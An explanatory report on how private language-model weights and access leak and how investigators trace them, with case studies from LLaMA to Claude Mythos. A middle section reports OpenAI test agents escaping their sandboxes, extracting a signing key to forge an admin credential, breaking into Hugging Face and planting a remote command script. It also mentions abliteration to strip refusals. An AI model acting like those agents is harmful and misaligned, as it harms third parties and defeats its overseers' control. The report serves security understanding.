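# How private language models leak, and how a leaked or copied model is traced

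## What a language model consists of and which parts can leak

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a passage continues. This training enables it to write, translate, summarise and program. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. Others keep the files private and limit use to themselves or to people they have approved. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, at first withheld its GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear of misuse, and in 2020 it offered the larger GPT-3 only as an online service.

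A private model leaks when people the developer did not authorise obtain its files, gain use of it or acquire its abilities. For example, a file can turn up on a public download site, strangers can log in to a service meant for a few customers, or a competitor can train a new model on the private model's answers. An investigator first has to establish what the outsider obtained, because that determines what harm can follow and whether the developer can still stop it. Tracing is the attempt to work out whether a file or service of uncertain origin derives from a particular private model and, if it does, whose copy it was.

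### The parts of a model

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. In a network with a single unit that computes 0.8 × input + 0.1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.1. A large model does the same kind of multiplication and addition with billions of weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the American research institute RAND, defines them as the learnable parameters that encode an AI's core intelligence. The developer paid for the computing time that produced them, and they are the part of the model that an outsider cannot easily rebuild.

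To run the weights, a person also needs the architecture and the tokenizer. The architecture specifies how the weights are combined, including how many layers the network has, how wide they are, and how they connect. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has twelve layers and can take in 1,024 tokens, or units of text, at a time. The tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. GPT-3's tokenizer cuts the word "tokenizer" into "token" and "izer". The architecture and tokenizer take up far less storage than the weights, and a weights file usually reveals much of the architecture because it lists the name and dimensions of every block of numbers.

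A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. A developer who saves one every thousand steps has fifty checkpoints after fifty thousand steps, and each is a working model that someone could copy. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For example, a law firm might fine-tune a general model on ten thousand answered questions about contracts. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can also use it to undo the refusals.

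Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only sixteen values. If those values are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.414 is rounded to 0.467, the nearest one. This makes the file smaller and the model less accurate, though the loss is often small enough that users accept it.

Most people never handle these files. They use a model through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send text to the developer's servers and receive the output. The program might send "Translate 'good morning' into French" and receive only "bonjour". Each request includes a key, a secret string of characters that identifies the account to the server.

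Before it produces a token, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j, where zᵢ is the logit of token i. Suppose only three tokens could follow "the cat sat on the", with logits of 2 for "mat", 1 for "floor" and 0 for "roof". Their probabilities are then 67, 24 and 9 per cent. An API that returns these numbers reveals more about the model than one that returns only the chosen word.

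Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. For example, a developer might give the teacher 100,000 mathematics problems, collect its worked solutions and fine-tune a smaller student on them. The student gets better at mathematics and solves problems more like the teacher, without anyone copying the teacher's weights. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

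### How large the files are

The size of a weights file in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. The time to transfer it is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection in bits per second. The table shows both figures for three model sizes. Meta gave LLaMA to approved researchers in 2023, and it soon spread to the public. Its largest version has 65 billion parameters. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest openly published model in July 2026.

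| Parameters | Bits per parameter | File size | Time at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 billion | 16 | 130 GB | 2.9 hours |
| 65 billion | 4 | about 33 GB | 43 minutes |
| 500 billion | 16 | 1 TB | about 22 hours |
| 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1.4 TB | 31 hours |
| 2.8 trillion | 16 | 5.6 TB | 5.2 days |

Real 4-bit files are slightly larger because they also store a scaling factor for each small group of weights. Even so, 33 GB fits in the combined memory of two gaming graphics cards, and the full 130 GB fits on a portable drive. A thief who can run programs on a machine with access to the weights can quantise them to 4 bits before transferring them, which cuts the amount of data to about a quarter.

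The time it takes to copy a model depends as much on line speed as on the model's size. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to transfer at 10 Gbit/s, 22 hours at 100 Mbit/s, and 93 days at 1 Mbit/s. Size therefore protects a model only if the developer limits outgoing bandwidth or monitors outgoing traffic.

### Four things an outsider can obtain

| What the outsider obtains | What the outsider can then do | Whether the developer can revoke it | What trace it leaves |
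|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Run the model on any suitable hardware, fine-tune it, strip its refusals, pass it on | No, once a usable copy is out | Perhaps a record of the transfer; no record at the developer of later use. Investigators can examine the file if they find it |
| Unauthorised use of a hosted model | Put questions and tasks to the model, within the service's filters and limits | Yes, by cancelling the key or the account. Output already delivered stays with the outsider | Requests in the developer's logs, often under somebody else's account |
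| Capabilities reproduced from outputs | Run a separate model that does some of the same things | Only the access that supplied the outputs; the student model remains | Large numbers of queries in the logs, and possible likenesses between the two models' answers |
| Facts about the internals | Build something similar, plan an attack, or publish the developer's plans | No; the developer can only change later models | Sometimes a record of who opened a document, often nothing |

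Anyone who has the weights also has most of the other items in the table. They can query the model without limit, read its logits and architecture directly, and distil it. The weights do not contain the method the developer used to make the model. In a later report, RAND treats such algorithmic insights as a separate target and identifies 44 ways of attacking them. It finds them harder to protect than weights because they are distributed. Weights are a few very large files, whereas a training method exists in code, documents and the memories of the people who worked on it, and an engineer who changes employers still knows it without having copied anything.

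Other facts leak through carelessness. In March 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents because its content management system made uploaded files public by default. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), these included drafts announcing an unreleased model. The drafts revealed Claude Mythos's proposed names, its rank above the company's existing Opus models, its high running costs and Anthropic's view of its skill in cyberattacks, but they did not enable anyone to run or query the model.

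Reproduced capabilities are the hardest loss to measure. In July 2026 senior American officials described Chinese companies' distillation of American models as stealing. Transformer's newsletter issue *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reported this and added that nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability comes from distillation and how much from its developers' own ingenuity. A distilled model's strength is therefore poor evidence of how much its developers took. The outputs used for distillation can also come from a stolen account. The original developer then has two leaks to deal with, the account and the copied capabilities, and closing the account ends only the first.

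### Why a stolen key can be cancelled and a published file cannot

The server checks a key at every request, so the developer can revoke a stolen key and the next request will fail. The developer can't disable copied weights this way, because the program that runs them reads the file and never contacts the developer. If the developer persuades one site to delete the file, everyone who has already downloaded it still has a complete model and can upload it elsewhere. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of openly published models, says that they "cannot be recalled" after release, and the same is true of a stolen file that has spread. The main exception is an encrypted file, which a thief can't run without the decryption key.

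Cancelling leaked credentials one at a time achieves little against someone with a signing key, which can be used to create valid credentials at will. The developer has to replace the signing key itself. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing (programs in which a model carries out a task by issuing commands to a computer) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, using login credentials they had found exposed on the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on July 20, contacted Hugging Face, and learned that it had already replaced two of them. But the agents had also extracted a signing key from Artifactory, a server inside OpenAI that supplies software packages. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model recovered the key from leftover files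 and used it to create a new administrator credential, which Artifactory accepted.

### Open-weight release and leak

An open-weight model is one whose developer has deliberately published the weights. Anyone who has a model's weights, whether they were published or leaked, is technically able to run the model on their own hardware, out of the developer's sight, and to alter it. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's investigators analysed the attack by running GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on the company's own machines. Commercial services had blocked their requests as suspected hacking, and ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* notes that running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the leaked credentials inside the company.

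Altering a model can remove its safeguards. One technique, called abliteration, stops a model from refusing requests, including harmful ones. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 search results for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, and quotes a security executive who says every open-weight model has an abliterated version. Some of those results are probably variants of the same model, but the count leaves little doubt that ordinary users can apply the technique. According to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 finds that misuse is also harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models.

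A leak differs from a release in that the developer did not authorise it. A developer who publishes weights chooses the version, can test it beforehand and can attach a licence. A leak may contain any checkpoint, including one that has not yet had its safety training. The distinction also affects what an investigator can conclude from a match. If a suspect service runs a descendant of a private model, the weights have leaked, whereas the operator of a service running a descendant of a published model may have done nothing wrong, or may at most have broken the licence.

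### Agents outside and weights inside

Weights leak when a copy of the numbers leaves the developer's control. In the July 2026 incident, agents issued commands to outside machines, but neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators reported that any weights had left the company. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes models "escaping" internal testing, which a newcomer could easily take to mean that copies of the models had left the companies.

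OpenAI ran the agents' commands in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep those commands away from everything else, but the agents found a way from there to the internet. During the break-in, they installed a small control script on Hugging Face's servers. Every five seconds the script fetched new instructions from a public dataset, carried them out and uploaded the results. The script was useless without a model somewhere to write the instructions, and OpenAI could stop the model. On July 25 it ended all use and training of the research model chiefly responsible. OpenAI could not have stopped a copy on someone else's hardware this way.

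OpenAI lists what the agents took from Hugging Face, including production credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Its account of the incident describes no transfer of weights out of OpenAI. By July 23 the company had locked down the weights of the model family involved. Six days later it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, and it has since moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the original copies. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI also promises to control access to weights more tightly in general. These precautions do not show that no weights had left OpenAI.

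It is fair to ask whether the weights left OpenAI's servers, because on July 19 agents held administrator rights over one of the company's computing clusters and had credentials for the service that stores its secrets. The commentary *…but have the weights left the server?* calls on OpenAI to prove that no copy is running elsewhere, though it offers no evidence of one and concedes that the idea does not seem "all that likely". An independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, could not settle the matter because the agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, not the extent of the security compromise (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). For now, the view that the weights stayed inside rests on OpenAI's own account and the absence of any sign that they left.

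## Finding out how a model's weights got out

OpenAI reports no sign that its weights left the company in July 2026. Other developers have found theirs on public download sites without knowing who had let the files out. The source of a leak affects what the developer does next. It can stop supplying a customer who leaked the model, but an intruder who took it may still be in the network when the developer finishes its next model.

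An investigator has five routes to consider. An approved recipient or a customer's employee may have passed on a copy. The developer's staff may have uploaded the files by mistake or too early. An intruder may have copied them over the network, or an insider may have carried them out. Identifying the leaked version narrows the list of possible sources, because few people hold any one unreleased checkpoint. The time of the first public post rules out anyone who obtained the files later.

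### An approved recipient: Meta's LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, in versions with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. It published the program for running them but gave the weights only to approved applicants from universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories. About a week later, an anonymous user posted a torrent of the weights on the message board 4chan. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so no single site has to host it. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

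Accounts differ on when the post appeared and which models it offered, and both details would matter to an investigator. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* dates the post to Friday, March 3. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) says a user called "llamanon" posted on a Thursday evening, Indian time, and mentions only the smallest and largest models, whereas *Runaway LLaMA* says the link led to the entire package. At 16 bits per weight, all four models take up about 235 GB, which would take more than five hours to download at 100 Mbit/s. Meta could therefore rule out anyone who started downloading too late to have a full copy by the time of the post, but getting the date wrong by a day would clear or implicate the wrong people. If Meta compared download times with the time of the post, it has not published the result.

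Outsiders used the access rules to infer how the weights got out. Al-Sibai, in *Facebook’s Powerful ChatGPT Competitor Leaks on 4Chan*, reasoned that the leaker was most likely someone with early access. That is plausible, and a Meta spokesperson told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". But the torrent would have been the same whether an approved researcher posted the file, shared it with a colleague who posted it, or had it stolen by a hacker.

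Nobody could tell from the files who had leaked them, because Meta had given every recipient the same ones. llama.cpp, an independent program for running LLaMA, later included a single list of checksums for them. A checksum is a short number computed from a file's contents, and it almost always changes if even one bit of the file does. A matching checksum confirmed that a file was genuine LLaMA, but not whose copy it had been. To trace the leak from the files, Meta would have had to put a different fingerprint in each copy before sending it.

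People who openly used LLaMA after it leaked were not necessarily connected with the leak. Soon after the leak, the AI researcher Shawn Presser was posting the model's imitations of Star Trek characters. A reporter asked him to confirm that he had downloaded the models from 4chan, and he answered that he had downloaded them from Facebook, according to the exchange he published (shawwn, 2023).

Meta did not deny the leak. It began sending takedown requests on March 6, and Hugging Face removed the copies Meta had identified. Two weeks later, the code-sharing site GitHub removed a script that fetched the weights from another server. The torrent kept working. A GitHub user had proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's installation instructions. According to Fortune (2023), Meta said it would keep sharing its models with researchers.

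### A customer's employee: miqu-1-70b

Around January 28, 2024, a Hugging Face user, Miqu Dev, uploaded a language model, miqu-1-70b. A 4chan user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it that day. VentureBeat recounts that people then tried to work out where it came from. The upload's description specified the same prompt format, or layout for a user's message, as the one used by Mistral, a French company that publishes some of its models and keeps others private. The name could be short for "Mistral quantised". The model also scored close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on the EQ-Bench test, so it was unlikely that an amateur had made it.

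Each of these clues had an innocent explanation. Anyone can choose a suggestive name, and a hobbyist who fine-tunes one of Mistral's published models will normally keep its prompt format. Some users suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model, since it was known for releasing models with little announcement. Others suspected a rogue employee or customer.

On January 31, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed where miqu came from. He wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had made that model by retraining Meta's Llama 2, so that the company could start working quickly with a few selected customers. Comparing the weights would therefore have correctly linked miqu to Llama 2, but an investigator who relied only on that comparison could have mistaken a private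 model for one of Llama 2's many public derivatives.

Mensch named neither the customer nor the employee, and he did not explain how Mistral had found the customer. Mistral may have identified the copy by its watermark, if it had given each customer a different one, but Mensch did not claim this. Mistral had only a few early customers, so it could also have checked which of them had received that version and asked them. The case is therefore suggestive evidence, at best, that leakers can be caught through planted marks.

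The leaked files were quantised, and another user soon converted them into what a researcher quoted by VentureBeat called a "good unquantized version". This kind of conversion changes the format but doesn't recover the lost precision. A weight that quantisation rounded from 0.414 to 0.467 is still 0.467 in the 16-bit file. The converted file is easier to fine-tune, but its size isn't evidence of a second, more complete leak.

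Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not demand that Hugging Face remove the model. Removing it would probably have achieved little. When a Hugging Face user asked for its removal in the discussion *Ethical issue(s)*, another replied that he would upload the files again himself, and a third was already sharing them by torrent.

### Mistaken and early uploads

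In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, they had "accidentally missed" Microsoft's required pre-release toxicity test, which checks how readily a model produces abusive or otherwise harmful text. Several people had already downloaded the model, and they put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face.

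The researchers had announced the release themselves, so nobody had to search for the source. Microsoft needed to find out why its release process had let an untested model through, and it declined to comment to 404 Media. The case is on the border between a release and a leak, because the researchers meant to publish the weights but had not completed the steps required for authorisation.

On July 22, 2024, the day before Meta released Llama 3.1, a torrent of the model's largest version, with 405 billion parameters, appeared on 4chan. Someone also put the files on Hugging Face under the name miqu-2, a reference to the Mistral leak. At 16 bits per weight, the files total 810 GB and take 18 hours to download at 100 Mbit/s, so many of those who downloaded the leaked copy gained only a few hours over waiting for the release.

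It is unclear whether the leak was a mistaken upload. Someone at Meta could have made a repository public too soon, but a partner's employee could just as easily have leaked the model, since cloud companies that planned to offer it from the day of release needed copies beforehand. Meta has not published an explanation. After the official release, it had little reason to look hard for one, except to learn whether the same weakness could expose a model it did not intend to publish.

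### A network intrusion: NovelAI

The clearest public case of an intruder taking weights involves an image model. NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories and generating anime-style pictures, built its image generator by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, an openly published model. It opened the generator to subscribers on October 3, 2022. On October 6, an intruder broke into the company's GitHub account and other repositories, and a torrent with source code and the image model's weights soon appeared on 4chan. NovelAI acknowledged the breach within about a day but has not publicly identified the intruder.

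The contents of the NovelAI torrent indicated how the files got out. It included the model's weights and the code that ran the service, neither of which subscribers received when they requested pictures. Whoever assembled the torrent must have reached the company's internal storage or obtained the files from someone who had. The LLaMA torrent offered no such clue, because people at different institutions could have legitimately obtained identical files.

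Users could also check that the leaked weights were the ones NovelAI was running. An image generator of this type starts from random noise, generated from a number called the seed, and refines it step by step into a picture. With the same weights, prompt, settings and seed, it produces nearly the same picture every time. Users copied the prompt, settings and seed from a picture made by the paid service, ran the leaked model with them and compared the results. A close match is strong evidence that the weights are the same, because another model would turn the same noise into a visibly different picture.

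Intruders at language-model companies have so far taken material other than model weights. In July 2024, The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into an internal OpenAI discussion forum early in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems that held its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but not the public, so outsiders learned of the breach only because someone told the newspaper, more than a year after it happened.

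### Insiders: Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took documents about the specialised chips that train and run the company's AI, the systems built around them, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips as one supercomputer. The charges did not concern any model's weights, though he is sometimes described as having stolen Google's AI. Such documents could help a competitor build a data centre, but nobody could use them to run a Google model.

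For about a year from May 2022, Ding copied text from internal files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors said this helped him evade immediate detection. Google found the uploads in late December 2023, some nineteen months after the first, when it searched its network records of his past activity. It searched them only after learning that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up.

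The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced the original indictment, which charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets while secretly working for two companies in China. Prosecutors later added charges of economic espionage. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of stealing confidential information, which Mint puts at thousands of pages.

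The allegations against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, have not been proven. On September 30, 2026, staff found an audio recorder plugged into a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was wrapped in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. Investigators believe someone put it there about two days earlier. Federal authorities arrested Alfozan on October 9 and charged him with intercepting, or trying to intercept, spoken conversations. He has pleaded not guilty.

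National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* describes the complaint's evidence linking the engineer to the device. Prosecutors allege that cameras recorded him near the room several times, although he had no permission to enter it. They say he used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and executives' whereabouts, and that someone used a chatbot account in his spouse's name to ask about building and hiding recording equipment. On October 5, cameras allegedly showed him checking behind the television where staff had found the recorder five days earlier. Later that day, security staff found a second, similar device in a bag he had left unattended.

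Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, reports that OpenAI said nobody took weights, source code or customer data. The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* more cautiously reports that OpenAI has no indication that he improperly accessed them. This claim is easier to defend, because a company can search its logs for improper access but cannot prove that none took place. A recorder in a meeting room could capture what people said about research and business plans, but not weights.

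By late November the case looked less like espionage than early official statements had suggested. Prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. On November 24, Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to The New York Times, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*, a prosecutor said at the same hearing that investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer may have such material for legitimate reasons, and the charge does not cover it. The trial is due to begin on January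 20, 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

Insiders are difficult to investigate because much of what they do is part of their job. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for detecting insider threats, told Mint that the usual approach is to verify a person's identity and then trust what they do. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Ding's case fits the description, since Google knew who Ding was and had given him access to the files.

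### Has anyone stolen a leading closed model?

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a theft of the weights of a leading closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and its successors or Anthropic's Claude. The weights of two private models, LLaMA and miqu, did leak, but Meta had already sent LLaMA to many outsiders, and Mensch called miqu an old model. A file offered under a famous name, such as the alleged Numbat checkpoint, needs examining before it counts as a leak.

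This record is weaker evidence of good security than it may seem. The people who leaked LLaMA and miqu posted the files where thousands would see them. A government or competitor that stole weights for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret. The developer might not notice the loss, or might choose not to announce it, as OpenAI chose not to announce the forum breach.

Such a theft also seems feasible. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments rated the leading laboratories at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale, leaving their models exposed to state-sponsored hackers. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that Reuters could not verify the report, which relied on two unnamed people. The report described a weakness, not an actual theft. An investigator can say only that the public record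 contains no confirmed case and that a well-executed theft might not appear in it.

### What people did with the leaked weights

On March 10, 2023, a week after the LLaMA torrent, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp. Meta's program was written for a powerful graphics card, but llama.cpp could run on a laptop's ordinary processor because it used quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. At 16 bits per weight, the smallest LLaMA takes up about 13 GB. Gerganov's program stored each weight in 4 bits and kept a scaling factor for every 32 weights, which reduced the file to about 4 GB, small enough for the memory of a common laptop.

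As Meta supplied it, LLaMA could only continue a text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. Researchers soon trained it to follow instructions. On March 13, a Stanford group announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions and answers that the group had generated with an OpenAI model. The group put the cost at less than $600. Because Alpaca was trained on another model's output, it is an early example of distillation as well as a derivative of LLaMA.

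Stanford's researchers belonged to the group that Meta was willing to approve, so they could have made Alpaca without the leaked torrent. The leak let people outside that group repeat the work and build on it. Within weeks, hobbyists were fine-tuning their own versions on single graphics cards.

The licence barred researchers from passing on Meta's weights, so some published only the difference between each fine-tuned weight and the original. If a LLaMA weight was 0.414 and fine-tuning had changed it to 0.420, the published file contained 0.006. A user who already had LLaMA could add these differences to the original weights to get the new model. Vicuna, a popular chatbot based on LLaMA, was released in this form. The method formally complied with the licence, but anyone who had downloaded LLaMA from the torrent could also reconstruct the new model.

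The miqu leak led to a similar but smaller family of derivatives. Users fine-tuned miqu and merged it with other models, and some of the results, such as Midnight Miqu, became popular for writing fiction. These models have no valid licence, because neither the customer's employee nor the uploader had the right to grant one. A company that adopts one may not know this, since someone several steps removed from the leak can publish a model under a new name with a permissive licence.

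### Did the predicted spam and phishing arrive?

Critics of the LLaMA leak expected people to misuse the model quickly. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted a lot of personalised spam and phishing. CyberScoop judged that generating spam or disinformation with LLaMA was "eminently possible", but that fine-tuning it for other harmful tasks would take a fair amount of technical skill. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried more about undiscovered abilities. He argued that the more widely a model spreads, the more likely someone is to find a dangerous one.

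In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained to Meta that LLaMA would write a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, a request that ChatGPT refused. This showed that LLaMA could write scam messages and lacked a safeguard against doing so, but not that fraudsters were using it or that it improved their messages.

There is little evidence of actual use. In July 2023, the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot that criminals could buy to write phishing emails. Its seller said it was based on GPT-J, which the volunteer group EleutherAI had published in 2021, so one of the first well-known criminal chatbots apparently did not use the leaked weights. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with links to the military had built an intelligence tool on a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Meta had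 published Llama 2 in the same size by then, so the report does not show that the tool depended on leaked weights.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much spam or phishing came from LLaMA, and it would be hard to make one. A phishing email does not show which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it. The developer has no log of what a model writes on a criminal's own computer. Even if phishing rose after March 2023, the rise could be due to ChatGPT, which had appeared three months before the leak, to other published models, or to causes unrelated to AI. Seized computers containing LLaMA and the messages it had written would be better evidence, but one such case would be little help in estimating the total.

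The prediction therefore remains unconfirmed. A large and sudden wave of fraud that depended on LLaMA would probably have shown up in criminal cases or security companies' reports, so the strongest versions of the prediction look wrong, though a modest increase could have gone unnoticed.

### Did the LLaMA leak do more harm than good?

Those who think the leak did harm can point out that the harm is permanent and that Meta has lost control of the model. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA "in the worst place of all". Law-abiding members of the public still lacked permission to use it, but any malicious person who looked for it could get it. The leak also damaged a promising compromise, in which Meta tried to let researchers study a model without giving it to everyone. A single recipient could apparently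 defeat that arrangement within a week. Other developers had reason to conclude that they must either keep their weights entirely to themselves or publish them.

The argument that the leak of Meta's LLaMA did little harm rests largely on what would have happened anyway. Criminals already had GPT-J and other published models, and anyone with an internet connection could use ChatGPT. On July 18, 2023, Meta published Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. If Meta had already planned this release, the leak gave malicious users a head start of about four and a half months, with a model that Llama 2 soon surpassed. It also gave students, programmers and small companies a capable model to run and study on their own machines. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reported the view that greater access would improve AI safety because more people could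 look for a model's faults.

It is far harder to judge whether the leak did more good than harm if it caused Meta to publish Llama 2, because the leak would then be partly responsible for the good and harm that followed from Meta's later open models. A participant in the *Ethical issue(s)* discussion asserted that Llama 2 would not exist without the leak, and Meta may well have been encouraged by how quickly outsiders improved the first model. But Meta had favoured sharing its models before the leak and told reporters that it would continue, so one would expect it to publish Llama 2 even if no leak had occurred.

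The available evidence suggests that the LLaMA leak probably did little net harm. It led to software and research that people still use, whereas the harm is mostly conjecture. But those benefits are easier to count than fraud by unknown people, and LLaMA was a less capable model from 2023. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could find and exploit weaknesses in a company's systems, so the LLaMA leak gives little reason to expect that posting their weights on 4chan would also do little harm.

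### The cases compared

Leaks on public sites came to light within hours or days, largely because the leakers or other users advertised them. Ding kept what he took to himself, and Google did not find out for nineteen months. Most cases in the table are public leaks, so the table probably understates how long a secret theft of weights would go unnoticed.

| Case | Route | What left the developer's control | Time to discovery | Leaker identified? |
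|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Approved recipient, by inference | Weights | At most about a week after Meta began granting access | Not publicly |
| miqu-1-70b, January 2024 | Customer's employee | Quantised weights | About three days from upload to Mistral's confirmation | Mistral traced the leak to a customer's employee but gave no name |
| WizardLM 2, April 2024 | Premature upload by Microsoft researchers | Weights | A few hours | Yes; the researchers published it openly |
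| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Unknown; early upload or a partner | Weights, a day before release | Less than a day after the torrent appeared | Not publicly |
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Network intrusion | Image-model weights and source code | About a day | Not publicly |
| Linwei Ding, 2022–2023 | Insider | Documents on AI infrastructure; no weights among the charges | About nineteen months from the first upload | Yes; convicted in January 2026 |
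| Abdulrahman Alfozan, 2026 | Insider, alleged | Allegedly recordings of meetings; OpenAI reports no sign of improper access to weights | About two days for the recorder | Charged; has pleaded not guilty |

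## Finding and closing unauthorised access to a private model

An outsider can use a private model without having its weights if they have an account or key that the developer's servers accept. The developer can revoke this access, but first it has to notice the intrusion and identify the account or key.

### How a server decides who may use a model

A server that hosts several models should run two checks on every request. Authentication identifies the account that the key belongs to, and authorisation determines whether that account may use the requested model. Suppose a contractor has a key for testing a developer's public models and sends a request to an unreleased one. The request passes authentication because the key is genuine, so the server will answer it unless it also checks the list of accounts approved for the unreleased model and finds that the contractor's isn't there.

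Without such a list, the contractor needs only the model's name or address to gain access. That is weak protection, because developers tend to name models to a pattern. Three product names, ten version numbers and any date in the past year give only 10,950 combinations, whereas a random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

Outsiders also get in with keys that an authorised user accidentally published, lent to a friend or had stolen. Competitors sometimes open accounts under false names to collect outputs for distillation, though mostly on models that anyone can pay to use.

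### What an investigator checks

The investigator first lists who holds credentials for the model, including staff, customers, contractors and automated programs. Shared keys make this difficult because if twenty people at a supplier use one key, the developer's log records them as a single user.

The next step is to find out which models each key can reach. A key issued for one experiment may work for every model the company runs. The investigator also has to check vendor environments, the systems on which outside companies do work for the developer. The developer's log may show only which vendor a request came from, in which case the investigator needs the vendor's records to tell which worker sent it.

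A useful log records the time of each request, the key, the model, the network address and the amount of text. The clearest warning sign is a request to a private model from an account that isn't approved to use it. A key used from two distant cities within an hour is also suspicious, though an employee using a VPN can produce the same pattern.

Finally, the investigator measures the time between exposure and revocation. If someone publishes a file containing a key on March 1, a colleague deletes the file on March 4 and the developer revokes the key on March 10, the exposure lasts nine days. Anyone who copied the key before the file was deleted could keep using it until March 10, so the investigator has to examine the logs up to that date.

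### Claude Mythos Preview: a restricted release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The company said the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it offered access through a programme for securing important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

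Press accounts disagree about when the model debuted. Fortune (2026) put it in February, and Breached.company's *Mythos Inside* (2026) put it on April 10. Anthropic's own announcement is dated Tuesday, April 7, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), published the next day, also says the company made the announcement on Tuesday. April 7 is therefore correct, but Anthropic said many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so a search of the logs for unauthorised requests would have to start well before the announcement.

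### How the Discord group reached Mythos

On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos regularly. According to an anonymous source, they first gained access on the day Anthropic announced it. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) noted that this was before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had access.

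The forum was a channel on the chat service Discord where members look for information about unreleased models. They use bots, among other things, to search public sites such as GitHub for details that developers have left there. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reproduces Bloomberg's account of how the group gained access to Mythos. One person had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software through contract work for a company. The group then guessed Mythos's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models.

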